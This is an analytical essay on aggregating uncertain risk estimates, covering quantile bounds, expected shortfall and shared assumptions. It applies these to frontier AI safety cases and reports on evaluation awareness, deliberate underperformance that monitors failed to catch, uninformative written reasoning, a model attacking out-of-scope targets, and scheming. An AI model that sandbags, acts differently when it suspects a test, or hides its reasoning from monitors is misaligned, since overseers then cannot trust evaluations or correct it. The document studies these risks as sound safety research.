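If each of the four sets of tests had its own independent 4% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one was invalid would be about 15%, which also exceeds 5%. One shared doubt can therefore be easier to accommodate at a fixed confidence level than four separate ones, although all four estimates fail together if the shared doubt proves correct.

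### When bounds add exactly

If all the risks rise and fall together, their bounds add exactly. Such risks are called comonotonic, meaning that each is an increasing function of a single underlying quantity $Z$. Total risk is then also an increasing function of $Z$, so when $Z$ is at its 95% quantile, each individual risk and the total are at theirs.

Correlation is also at its maximum in this case. The total's bound can exceed the sum of the bounds only when correlation is below that maximum. Embrechts and colleagues report that practitioners often get confused about this and assume that adding the bounds gives the worst possible result.

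If two risks are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, in any unit, the 95% bound on each is 0.95. The table below gives the 95% bound on their sum and on the sum of two risks that each follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a longer upper tail.

| How the two risks are related | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One is high exactly when the other is low | 1.00 | 3.71 |
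| Independent | 1.68 | 4.74 |
| Rise and fall together | 1.90 | 5.99 |
| Worst possible | 1.95 | 7.38 |

For two independent uniform risks, the probability that the sum exceeds $s$ is $(2-s)^2/2$ when $s$ is above 1, which equals 5% at $s = 1.68$. If the two risks are always equal, the sum is twice one of them and has a 5% probability of exceeding 1.90.

The 95% bound on the sum can get close to 1.95 if the risks enter their top 5.1% together but, within that range, one is higher when the other is lower. Suppose $Y$ equals $1.949 - X$ whenever $X$ is above 0.949. The sum is then 1.949 with a probability of 5.1%, so it exceeds any lower figure more than 5% of the time, which is too often for a 95% bound. Narrowing the range from 5.1% towards 5% brings the sum arbitrarily close to 1.95. The bound never needs to be higher than 1.95, because splitting the 5% equally between the risks gives each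 a 97.5% bound of 0.975, and these add up to a 95% bound of 1.95 under any dependence.

This arrangement is worse than perfect correlation because a 95% bound marks the bottom of the worst 5% of cases. When the two uniform risks rise and fall together, the worst 5% of totals run from 1.90 to 2.00, so the bound is 1.90, and the totals near 2.00 do not raise it. If, within the worst 5%, the higher values of one risk are paired with the lower values of the other, those totals are all about 1.95, which is the highest the bound can be.

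The effect is much larger in the four-threat example. Suppose the cruxes fail only in threes, and each of the four possible trios fails with a probability of 1.33%. Each crux belongs to three trios, so it still fails 4% of the time. But there is now a 5.3% chance that total risk is 6.1%, so the 95% bound rises from 0.4% in version B to 6.1%. The bound rises even though the correlation between any two risks falls from 1 to about 0.65. No form of dependence can produce a higher bound, since 6.1% is also what the developer got by splitting the doubt unequally.

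Real cruxes are unlikely to fail in such a neat pattern. But version A is not contrived, and its bound is still 2.3%, so assuming perfect correlation is not a safe default when reporting confidence bounds.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general problem of how large or small a sum can be when only the separate distributions are known. Makarov (1981), in *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables*, solved it for two variables, and Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987), in *Best-possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum*, later found a simpler proof. For two risks, the worst possible bound is the lowest one obtainable by splitting the doubt:

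$$\sup\, q_{0.95}(X+Y) = \inf_{a+b=0.05}\big[q_{1-a}(X) + q_{1-b}(Y)\big].$$

The supremum on the left covers every possible dependence between $X$ and $Y$. Frank and colleagues also worked out the table's worst cases for uniform and exponential variables.

With more than two risks, splitting the allowed probability of error among them still gives a valid bound, but sometimes a smaller one is also valid. For four uniform risks, splitting gives 3.95, while the smallest valid bound is 3.90. Exact formulas exist only under certain conditions, so Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2013), in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation*, introduced an algorithm that computes the bounds numerically for large numbers of risks.

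### Value at risk

Much of this mathematics has been important in banking, where a quantile of a future loss is called value at risk. A bank's 99.9% value at risk over one year is the loss it has a 99.9% chance of not exceeding. Value at risk is an amount of money rather than an uncertain probability, but the same conditions determine whether such figures can be added.

Basel II, a set of international banking rules, requires banks that use their own models to hold capital against operational risks, such as fraud and system failures, at a 99.9% confidence level. If a bank can't validate its assumptions about the correlation between groups of these risks, it has to add up their values at risk. Shevchenko and Peters point out that adding them is equivalent to assuming that the groups rise and fall together, and that the sum is not the most conservative estimate.

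Embrechts and colleagues calculated how far the sum of separate bounds could be from the correct bound on the total. They used eight risks with very long tails, each with a probability of $1/(1+x)^2$ of exceeding $x$. The 99.9% bounds add up to 245, but the correct bound on the total could be anywhere from 31 to 465, depending on how the risks are related. Banks often treat the sum as an upper limit and deduct 10 to 30% because their risks are diversified. Here that would leave roughly 170 to 220, less than half of the worst case of 465.

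Knowing that the correlations are small may not help much either. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example of 1,000 borrowers who each have a 1% chance of defaulting, with correlations below 0.1. The worst-case 99.9% value at risk is 50 times the figure that applies if no once-in-a-thousand-years event has yet occurred. A 0.1% chance of a shock that makes every borrower default at once would add only about 0.1 to the correlation between any two of them. Similarly, an AI developer who had somehow measured modest correlations between her threat models could learn little from them about the worst cases.

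*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, uses theory and simulations to argue that in most practical applications the total's value at risk does not exceed the sum of the individual values at risk. This is true if the risks jointly follow a normal distribution, or another elliptical distribution, whatever the correlations. In the four-threat example, however, each risk is almost always small and occasionally twenty times larger. An AI risk estimate that depends on a crux will tend to look more like this than like a bell curve, so the result for ordinary financial portfolios probably doesn't carry over.

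### Expected shortfall

A risk measure is subadditive if its value for a total is never more than the sum of its values for the parts. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) includes this among four properties that a good risk measure should have. Value at risk can violate subadditivity, as the 95% bounds in version A do.

Expected shortfall never violates it. At the 95% level, it is the average over the worst 5% of cases, where value at risk marks only the point at which those cases begin. For one risk in the four-threat example, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases in which the crux fails and another 1% in which it holds. The expected shortfall is therefore

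$$\frac{4 \times 2\% + 1 \times 0.1\%}{5} = 1.62\%.$$

The four expected shortfalls add up to 6.48%. In version A, the expected shortfall of total risk is 2.7%, comfortably less than the sum.

The proof uses linearity of expectation again. Let $A$ be the worst 5% of cases for the *total* of two risks, $X+Y$. Then

$$ES(X+Y) = E[X+Y \mid A] = E[X \mid A] + E[Y \mid A] \le ES(X) + ES(Y).$$

The last step holds because the average of $X$ over any 5% of cases, including $A$, is at most its average over its own worst 5%, and the same goes for $Y$. The two sides are equal if the risks rise and fall together. So for expected shortfall, unlike a confidence bound, perfect correlation is the worst case.

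The definition needs care when a risk has only a few possible values, because the average of all values at or above the 95% bound is not subadditive in general (Acerbi and Tasche 2002, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*). In the example, the bound is 0.1%, which is the lowest possible value, so this average is the ordinary mean of 0.176%. Four of these add up to 0.704%, but the same calculation for total risk in version A gives 2.4%. Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts only as much of the boundary value's probability as is needed to make up exactly 5%, as in the calculation above. They prove that it is subadditive for any distribution with a finite expected loss.

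Expected shortfall gives the developer another valid 95% bound. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes can't be lower than the point where they begin, so the sum of the expected shortfalls is always at least as high as the 95% bound on the total. This sum is 3.90 for the four uniform risks, tighter than the 3.95 from splitting the doubt, and 6.48% in the four-threat example, slightly looser than 6.1%. Embrechts and colleagues show that with many risks, the worst possible value at risk for the total is usually close to this sum. For 56 of their long-tailed risks, the worst possible value at risk is 3,454 and the expected shortfalls add up to 3,486, while the individual values at risk add up to only 1,715.

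By 2013, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, was proposing to replace 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall for trading risks. But expected shortfall is just as hard to estimate from scarce data as value at risk, and it is infinite for some very long-tailed distributions. It is also harder to check against experience. A regulator can test a bank's 99% value at risk by counting how often losses exceed it, but testing an expected shortfall requires a model of how large those losses should be.

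## How does one shared assumption change the spread and tail of total risk?

In version B of the four-threat example, the shared crux has a 4% chance of failing, and total risk is 0.4% if it holds and 8% if it fails. Statisticians call this a mixture. The analyst works out the total for each case and weights the cases by their probabilities. The same method works when each case has a range of possible totals, and it shows how much of the spread comes from the crux.

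### The variance of a mixture

Let $C$ record whether the crux holds or fails. The law of total variance splits the variance of total risk, which is the square of its standard deviation, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid C]).$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the developer learned whether the crux held. The second part measures how much the expected total depends on whether the crux holds.

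Suppose there are $n$ threat models, and the crux fails with probability $p$. Each risk has a mean that is higher by $d$ if the crux fails. Each is also uncertain for reasons of its own, unrelated to the others, with a variance of $\tau^2$ whether or not the crux holds. Once the developer knows about the crux, only these separate doubts remain. Variances of independent quantities add, so the first part is $n\tau^2$. For the second, the expected total has two possible values that are $nd$ apart, and the variance of such a quantity is the square of the gap times $p(1-p)$. With a shared crux, therefore,

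$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = n\tau^2 + n^2d^2p(1-p).$$

If each threat model has its own crux, the risks are independent, each with a variance of $\tau^2 + d^2p(1-p)$. The total then has

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = n\tau^2 + n\,d^2p(1-p).$$

The formulas differ only in that $n$ replaces $n^2$. The standard deviation due to the cruxes therefore grows in proportion to $n$ when the threat models share a crux, and to $\sqrt{n}$ when they don't.

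In the four-threat example, $d$ is 1.9 percentage points, $p$ is 4%, and there are no separate doubts, so $\tau$ is zero. Each risk has a standard deviation of $1.9 \times \sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}$, or 0.372 points. The total's standard deviation is 0.74 points in version A, twice that of a single risk, and 1.49 points in version B, four times that of a single risk.

The gap in spread between separate and shared cruxes widens as the number of threat models grows. With sixteen threat models, the expected total is 2.8% whether the cruxes are separate or shared. The standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points if the cruxes are separate, the same as for four threat models that share one, and 5.96 points if all sixteen share one. Adding threat models with separate cruxes makes the total more predictable relative to its mean, just as selling more policies makes an insurer's losses more predictable.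 With a shared crux, the standard deviation stays at 2.1 times the mean however many threat models there are.

Uncertainty specific to each risk also matters less as the number of threat models grows. If each risk also had its own independent uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the shared crux would account for 86% of the total's variance with four threat models and 96% with sixteen. Refining the individual estimates would barely narrow the spread of the total while the crux remained unresolved.

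### Versions A and B compared

The standard deviation is a crude description of version B, where the total is never close to one standard deviation from its mean of 0.704%. The full distributions are more informative:

| Number of estimates whose crux fails | Total risk | Probability in version A | Probability in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 84.93% | 96% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 14.16% | 0% |
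| 2 | 4.2% | 0.88% | 0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 0.0003% | 4% |

A total of 8% is more than 15,000 times as likely in version B as in version A. A confidence bound is the first total in the table at which the cumulative probability reaches the required level. In version A, the first row gives 84.9% and the second brings the sum to 99.1%, so 2.3% is both the 95% and the 99% bound. In version B, the first row gives 96%, which is enough for a 95% bound but not for a 99% bound.

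Expected shortfall is the average total risk over the worst 5% of cases. In version A, that 5% consists of the 0.91% of cases where two or more cruxes fail and another 4.09% where only one fails, and the average is 2.7%. In version B, it consists of 4% of cases where the total risk is 8% and 1% where it is 0.4%, and the average is 6.5%.

| Summary of total risk | Version A, separate cruxes | Version B, shared crux |
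|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.704% | 0.704% |
| Standard deviation | 0.74% | 1.49% |
| 95% bound | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 99% bound | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 2.7% | 6.5% |

### Why sharing can lower a bound

Version B has twice the standard deviation of version A and more than twice the expected shortfall, but its 95% bound is less than a fifth of version A's. The bound leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, which is enough to exclude version B's single 4% chance of failure but not version A's four separate 4% chances.

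Let $p$ be the crux's probability of failure and $a$ the doubt that the bound allows. If all the threat models share the crux, the bound is the total when the crux holds if $p$ is no more than $a$, and the total when the crux fails if $p$ is greater. With separate cruxes, $a$ is instead compared with the probability that at least one fails, $1-(1-p)^n$. Sharing therefore lowers the bound when $a$ is between $p$ and $1-(1-p)^n$, here 4% and 15.1%, and otherwise raises it or leaves it the same.

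| Confidence level | Doubt allowed | Bound in version A | Bound in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 97% | 3% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% |

If each risk is also uncertain for its own separate reasons, a shared crux that fails with probability less than $a$ still uses up part of the allowance, as the chance of invalid tests did in the safeguards example.

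A 95% bound like version B's depends heavily on the estimated chance that the crux fails. If the developer raised that estimate from 4% to 6%, the bound would jump from 0.4% to 8%, while the expected total would rise from 0.70% to 0.86% and the expected shortfall from 6.5% to 8%. Evidence about a testing method is unlikely to distinguish a 4% chance of failure from a 6% chance. Requiring only a 95% bound also creates a bad incentive, because developers can lower the bound by basing every estimate on the same assumption.

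### Partly shared cruxes

Most real cases probably fall between the two versions. If the $n$ risks have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average correlation between pairs is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

The estimates can also have both shared and separate causes of error. Suppose the developer's testing software has a 2% chance of a fault that invalidates all four estimates, and each estimate also has about a 2% chance of being invalid for its own reason. Each estimate still has a 4% chance of being invalid, and the correlation between any two is 0.49. The standard deviation of the total is 1.17% and the expected shortfall is 4.7%, both between the values for versions A and B.

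With partial sharing, at least one estimate is wrong in about 10% of cases, so the 95% bound is 2.3%, as in version A. All four are wrong in 2% of cases, so the 99% bound is 8%, as in version B. Each bound equals the higher of the two versions' bounds at that level. Assuming that the truth lies between the two extremes happens to work here, but neither version alone has both bounds this high.

The threat models may also form groups, each with its own crux. The variance is then proportional to the sum of the squares of the group sizes. For four threat models, that sum is 4 if each has its own crux, 8 if they form two pairs, and 16 if they all share one crux, so splitting the single group into two pairs halves the variance.

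### Cruxes that offset each other

A crux can also raise one risk and lower another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that an AI system that recognises a test may behave well because of the test, or behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The test understates the risk in the first case and overstates it in the second.

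Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The developer estimated a 0.1% risk of sabotage from tests in which the system behaved well, and a 0.8% risk of unauthorised cyberattacks from simulations in which it attacked. If the tests are misleading, the true risks are 1% for sabotage and 0.2% for cyberattacks. The total risk is therefore 0.9% if the tests are a good guide and 1.2% if they are not, with a standard deviation of 0.14%. If the two estimates instead depended on separate, independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being false, the standard deviation would be 0.50%, and the 95% bound would be 1.8% instead of 1.2%. The expected total is 0.99% in both cases.

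Many risks can offset each other only to a limited extent. A variance can't be negative, so the formula above requires $\rho$ to be at least $-1/(n-1)$. For four equally uncertain risks, the average correlation can't be lower than −1/3, but it can be as high as 1.

### Whether tests reveal a system's full abilities

The most obvious candidate for a shared assumption is the one in version B, that the developer's tests reveal everything a system can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, calls the company's evaluations a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities. More prompting, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more.

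Astra's biology scores depend on how testers treat refusals. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and those refusals look like wrong answers unless the testers correct for them. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the company's 80% warning level. The same correction added between 4 and 15 percentage points on three other biology tests, but didn't move Astra across the warning level on any of them.

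Counting every refusal as a correct answer probably overstates what Astra knows, and OpenAI treats the corrected scores as upper bounds. But the uncorrected scores were all too low for the same reason, and an elicitation error would correlate the estimates for different threats in the same way. The testers could see the refusals, but weak prompting or deliberate underperformance by the system would be harder to notice.

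### Whether a system recognises tests

Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could invalidate evidence even if the testers did everything else right. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended. These remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

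Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, tracked the remarks through o3's training. Their frequency rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, but stayed at zero in capability tests, during a stage meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. This suggests a partly shared crux, which threatens estimates based on good behaviour more than those based on a lack of ability.

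The separation isn't clean, however, because a broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might grade or monitor the task, increased in both kinds of test. In one test, the researchers told the model that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. Signs of evaluation awareness increased over training in that version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. A capability test may therefore be more vulnerable when the system could gain from a low score, as it might if the score determines whether the developer can release it.

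Later measurements are mostly higher. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Anthropic says the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly higher than in prior models. The trend may not be uniform, since the news site Forkast reports that Apollo found a drop from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Forkast's report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Apollo did not have access to Sol's reasoning.

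Counting remarks may miss a lot of awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six smaller models with public weights. In each model, they found a pattern that distinguished test questions from ordinary users' messages better than chance. They then collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty test and had another AI system check them for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers did.

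Li and colleagues instead asked twelve models directly whether transcripts came from tests, using up to five questions per transcript. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Accuracy here is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

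Models could recognise capability tests too. When shown transcripts from Cybench, one of the two benchmarks used in SaferAI's cyber models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the "test" answer to one question 60% of the time and to another at least 95% of the time. Li and colleagues treat their method's results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

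None of these percentages is the probability that the crux fails. A system could recognise every test without changing its behaviour, or recognise a few and misbehave only in real use. The probability depends on whether recognising a test changes behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it reported modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, but limited effects on other evaluations. One explanation is that the model is more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Another, which Anthropic also raises, is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would do the same with real users.

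OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 coding tasks taken from employees' past work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also had 34 serious incidents of misbehaviour, compared with Sol's 73. This 53% reduction grew to about 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown awareness, whereas it should have shrunk if awareness explained the improvement. The result is evidence that awareness stated in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, but it doesn't rule out an effect of unstated awareness.

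Tests may also overstate the risk. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in real use.

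Apollo tested Astra for only three days. Because of this and the awareness rates, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about alignment either way. METR, another evaluation organisation, has similar concerns about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model showed awareness so often.

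### Whether written reasoning is informative

Much of this evidence comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that a system writes before it answers. Developers also use this reasoning to look for sabotage and deliberate underperformance. If the reasoning stops reflecting how the system reaches its decisions, developers lose a safeguard and a way to check their tests at once.

OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and more often left out what a monitor would need. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly on capability tests, its monitors did not reliably detect the underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this on its own initiative.

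These tests were adversarial, and in OpenAI's alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning that difficult tasks require. But the AI Security Institute estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that the estimate may be too high if Astra's training data included similar problems.

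This third crux makes the other two harder to check. Readers who find no sign of deliberate underperformance in the written reasoning will be more confident that the tests revealed the system's full abilities, and if they find no mention of a test, they will be more confident that its behaviour was genuine. If the reasoning is uninformative, there is less reason for either conclusion. The three cruxes are therefore correlated, and treating them as independent would understate the chance that several estimates are wrong together.

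### Which estimates would fail together

Each crux threatens some of the arguments a developer might make about the four threat models, and leaves others intact:

| Assumption that fails | Arguments it undermines | Arguments it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the system's full abilities | The system is unable to help much with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or to carry out sabotage | Security keeps thieves away from the weights; filters outside the system block dangerous requests |
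| The system behaves in tests as it does in use | The system doesn't attempt sabotage and refuses dangerous requests | Security protects the weights; the system lacks the necessary abilities, unless it underperformed on purpose |
| Written reasoning is informative | Monitors that read the reasoning would catch sabotage; testers would notice deliberate underperformance | Monitors that watch actions catch conspicuous sabotage; filters and security work as tested |

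The estimate for theft of the weights is the most independent of the four because it depends mainly on the company's security, though thieves might use a more capable system to help them break in. The sabotage estimate is the least independent because it can depend on all three assumptions. An argument from filters or from scarce laboratory skills would make the biological and cyber estimates less dependent on what the system can do.

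A more realistic version of the example would therefore have one crux about elicitation, shared by the biological, cyber and sabotage estimates, and a separate one for theft. If each crux has a 4% chance of failure, the expected total is still 0.704%, with a standard deviation of 1.18%, a 95% bound of 2.3%, a 99% bound of 6.1% and an expected shortfall of 5.4%. Giving each of the four estimates its own separate crux would produce the correct mean and 95% bound, but less than half the correct 99% bound.

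The 4% is invented, and it looks optimistic for elicitation. One scoring choice moved a biology result by 27 points, and OpenAI doubts it could reliably detect deliberate underperformance. If the elicitation crux had a 20% chance of failing, the expected total would be 1.6% and the 95% bound would be 6.1%. With three separate cruxes, each with a 20% chance of failing, the 95% bound would be 4.2%, so at that probability sharing one crux raises even the 95% bound.

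## Which form of risk claim do frontier safety cases use?

A shared crux can change a 95% bound on total risk but not the expected total, so readers of a safety case need to know which kind of figure it contains. Researchers proposing rules for safety cases mostly express limits as probabilities. In a series of reports on its own systems, Anthropic grades their risks in words such as "low".

### Limits stated as probabilities

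Clymer and colleagues include a risk limit in their definition of a safety case, for example a 0.1% probability of catastrophe during deployment. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, perhaps thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and say that worse outcomes should have lower probability thresholds.

A 0.1% threshold can mean two different things when the developer is unsure how large the risk is. Take two developers with the following beliefs:

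| | Possible values of the risk | Expected risk | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 0.05% (probability 98%) or 5% (probability 2%) | 0.149% | 0.05% |
| Developer Y | 0.02% (probability 90%) or 0.5% (probability 10%) | 0.068% | 0.5% |

Only developer Y may deploy if the threshold applies to expected risk, and only developer X may if it applies to a 95% bound. Expected risk is the more natural reading of the definition, because someone who has to give a single probability of catastrophe should average over the values the risk might have. Developer X is 98% confident that her risk is only half the limit, but the remaining 2% is enough to push her expected risk over it.

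Clymer and colleagues draw a safety case as a chart in which broad claims rest on narrower ones. An analyst may attach probabilities to the claims and combine them into an overall probability, but this is optional. If a developer skips this step, the safety case has a numerical limit but only a verbal argument, and an evaluator has to judge whether the argument is strong enough to show that the risk is below the limit.

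Combining probabilities is also harder than it looks when a developer runs millions of copies of a system. If each of $n$ copies has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the formula, which assumes they fail independently, gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the copies were identical and the same trigger made them all fail together, the chance would be one in a million. The union bound is 100% in both cases, which is correct but uninformative. Clymer and colleagues reject the formula because the copies' failures affect one another. They instead ask the developer to show that each small group of systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and then to look for ways the groups could cause one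 by interacting.

Buhl and colleagues come closer to asking for a confidence bound. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer has to meet the limit of one in ten million a year and explain how confident it is in each claim and in having met the objective. The developer could write "The risk is below this limit, and we are 95% sure of it" or just "we are highly confident", because Buhl and colleagues don't set a confidence level or require a number.

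The argument in their sketch contains no probabilities either. The developer argues that the system has not reached the capabilities that experts chose as red lines, with a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software. To get from this argument to a risk of one in ten million, someone would have to estimate how likely a system below the red lines is to cause a disaster anyway, and how likely the tests are to have missed a capability. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sufficient. But they insist that a developer who relies on capability thresholds must justify them, because following a company policy doesn't by itself show that the risk is acceptable.

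The main claim in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is that the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, without a numerical estimate of that risk. The developer supports the claim with an inability argument, using test tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack.

A claim like this is either true or false, so it isn't an estimate of risk. The developer can turn it into a confidence bound by stating the threshold for unacceptable risk and how confident they are that the system falls below it. Without a stated threshold, nobody can combine the claim with a similar one about biology. Two acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total, and calling each one acceptable doesn't specify how far below the threshold it is.

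### A limit for a whole industry

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested a much broader limit, a total existential risk of about 0.25% over the lifetime of an AI company. This includes risk from both misaligned systems and indirect routes such as the theft of a model's weights. He chose the figure partly by comparing it with ordinary mortality. Each year, about 0.7% of the world's population dies, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries.

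Greenblatt would prefer to give the whole industry one permanent risk budget of roughly 0.25% and let companies trade shares of it, because a separate limit for each company would allow more risk in a world with more companies. A company acting alone could guess its fraction of the industry and take that fraction of the budget. With a fifth of the industry, it would have 0.05%. If it expected to deploy 25 systems and divided its share equally, each system would have 0.002% to cover all its threat models.

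This budget requires more addition than any other proposal considered here, because it sums risks across threat models, systems, years and companies. Adding them works if the figures are expected risks, as explained earlier. A budget of 95% bounds would fail because splitting the 5% of doubt among hundreds of entries would require extreme confidence in each one.

Greenblatt recognises that an existential risk estimate depends heavily on who makes it. He means estimates by safety researchers whom AI companies and governments respect, and whose views he expects to be broadly similar to his own. His limit therefore applies to a degree of belief, so two qualified assessors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a company had exceeded the limit.

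He also distinguishes an 80% chance of safety from being very confident of safety in 80% of worlds. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If she has no test that could reduce her uncertainty, she can't be more than 80% confident that it is safe. With a test that nearly always detected a dangerous system and never flagged a safe one, her risk before testing would still be 20%. But the system would pass about 80% of the time, and she could then be 99.75% confident that it was safe. If it failed, she would know not to deploy it.

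Only the developer with the test could meet a 0.25% limit, and Greenblatt expects such tests to be hard to find. He is concerned about scheming, in which an AI system hides aims that conflict with its developer's. Even in the unlikely case that all the main kinds of evidence looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming only to around 3%. To meet the limit, the developer would then need further evidence or safeguards that reduce the risk about twelvefold. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of making safety cases at this standard.

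### Anthropic's verbal grades

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It found the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic knew of no complete document of this kind from another frontier developer.

The report is called a risk report because "safety case" might imply an argument for a level of risk fixed in advance, whereas its purpose was only to describe the existing level. Readers therefore can't treat "very low" as a claim that the risk meets a limit.

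Bowman and colleagues say how confident they are in the premises of their argument, but not in the grade itself. They are "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacks consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Deriving a confidence level for the grade from these premises would require numbers for both and some idea of how far doubts about them overlap.

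The full report, which Anthropic (2025) published alongside this summary, has the structure of a shared crux. It begins with general evidence about the system's abilities and tendencies, from tests, audits, monitoring and experience with similar systems. This evidence is strongly reassuring about routes to harm that require long and reliable work in secret, but less so about those that a single action could complete. The report then assesses how reassuring the general evidence is about each route, so a flaw in that evidence would affect several assessments at once.

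Bowman and colleagues describe several sabotage threat models as having "similar but low levels of absolute risk", and the overall risk as very low. A total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so "low" and "very low" can't be separate bands on one scale. "Low" probably includes "very low" here. That is normal usage, but it means a reader can't rank two risks by comparing their labels.

Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the overall risk as "Very low but not negligible". This is the risk that an AI system misuses its access to a powerful organisation, for example by inserting security flaws, in ways that significantly raise the chance of a future catastrophe. Such misuse would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, so anyone adding this risk to the risk of a biological attack would first have to estimate how often it would.

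In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison shows that Anthropic thought the risk had increased within the range covered by "very low", which the label alone would not have shown.

Anthropic has also mixed up the two lowest grades. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 first summarised alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" on June 25, 2026, to match the main text. This was only a slip in a summary, but the word had no figure beside it that could have alerted a reader.

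A month later, Anthropic graded Claude Opus 5 mainly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had found to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits, so it also received "very low". This is a sensible way to save effort, but it correlates the errors in the two grades, because a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5 unless the new tests exposed it.

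### How the August 2026 report defines risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains its most explicit account of what the grades refer to. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. This is an expected value. Anthropic divides the main part of it into three kinds of misalignment and writes each as a product, so that in outline

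$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} P_k \times H_k \times U_k.$$

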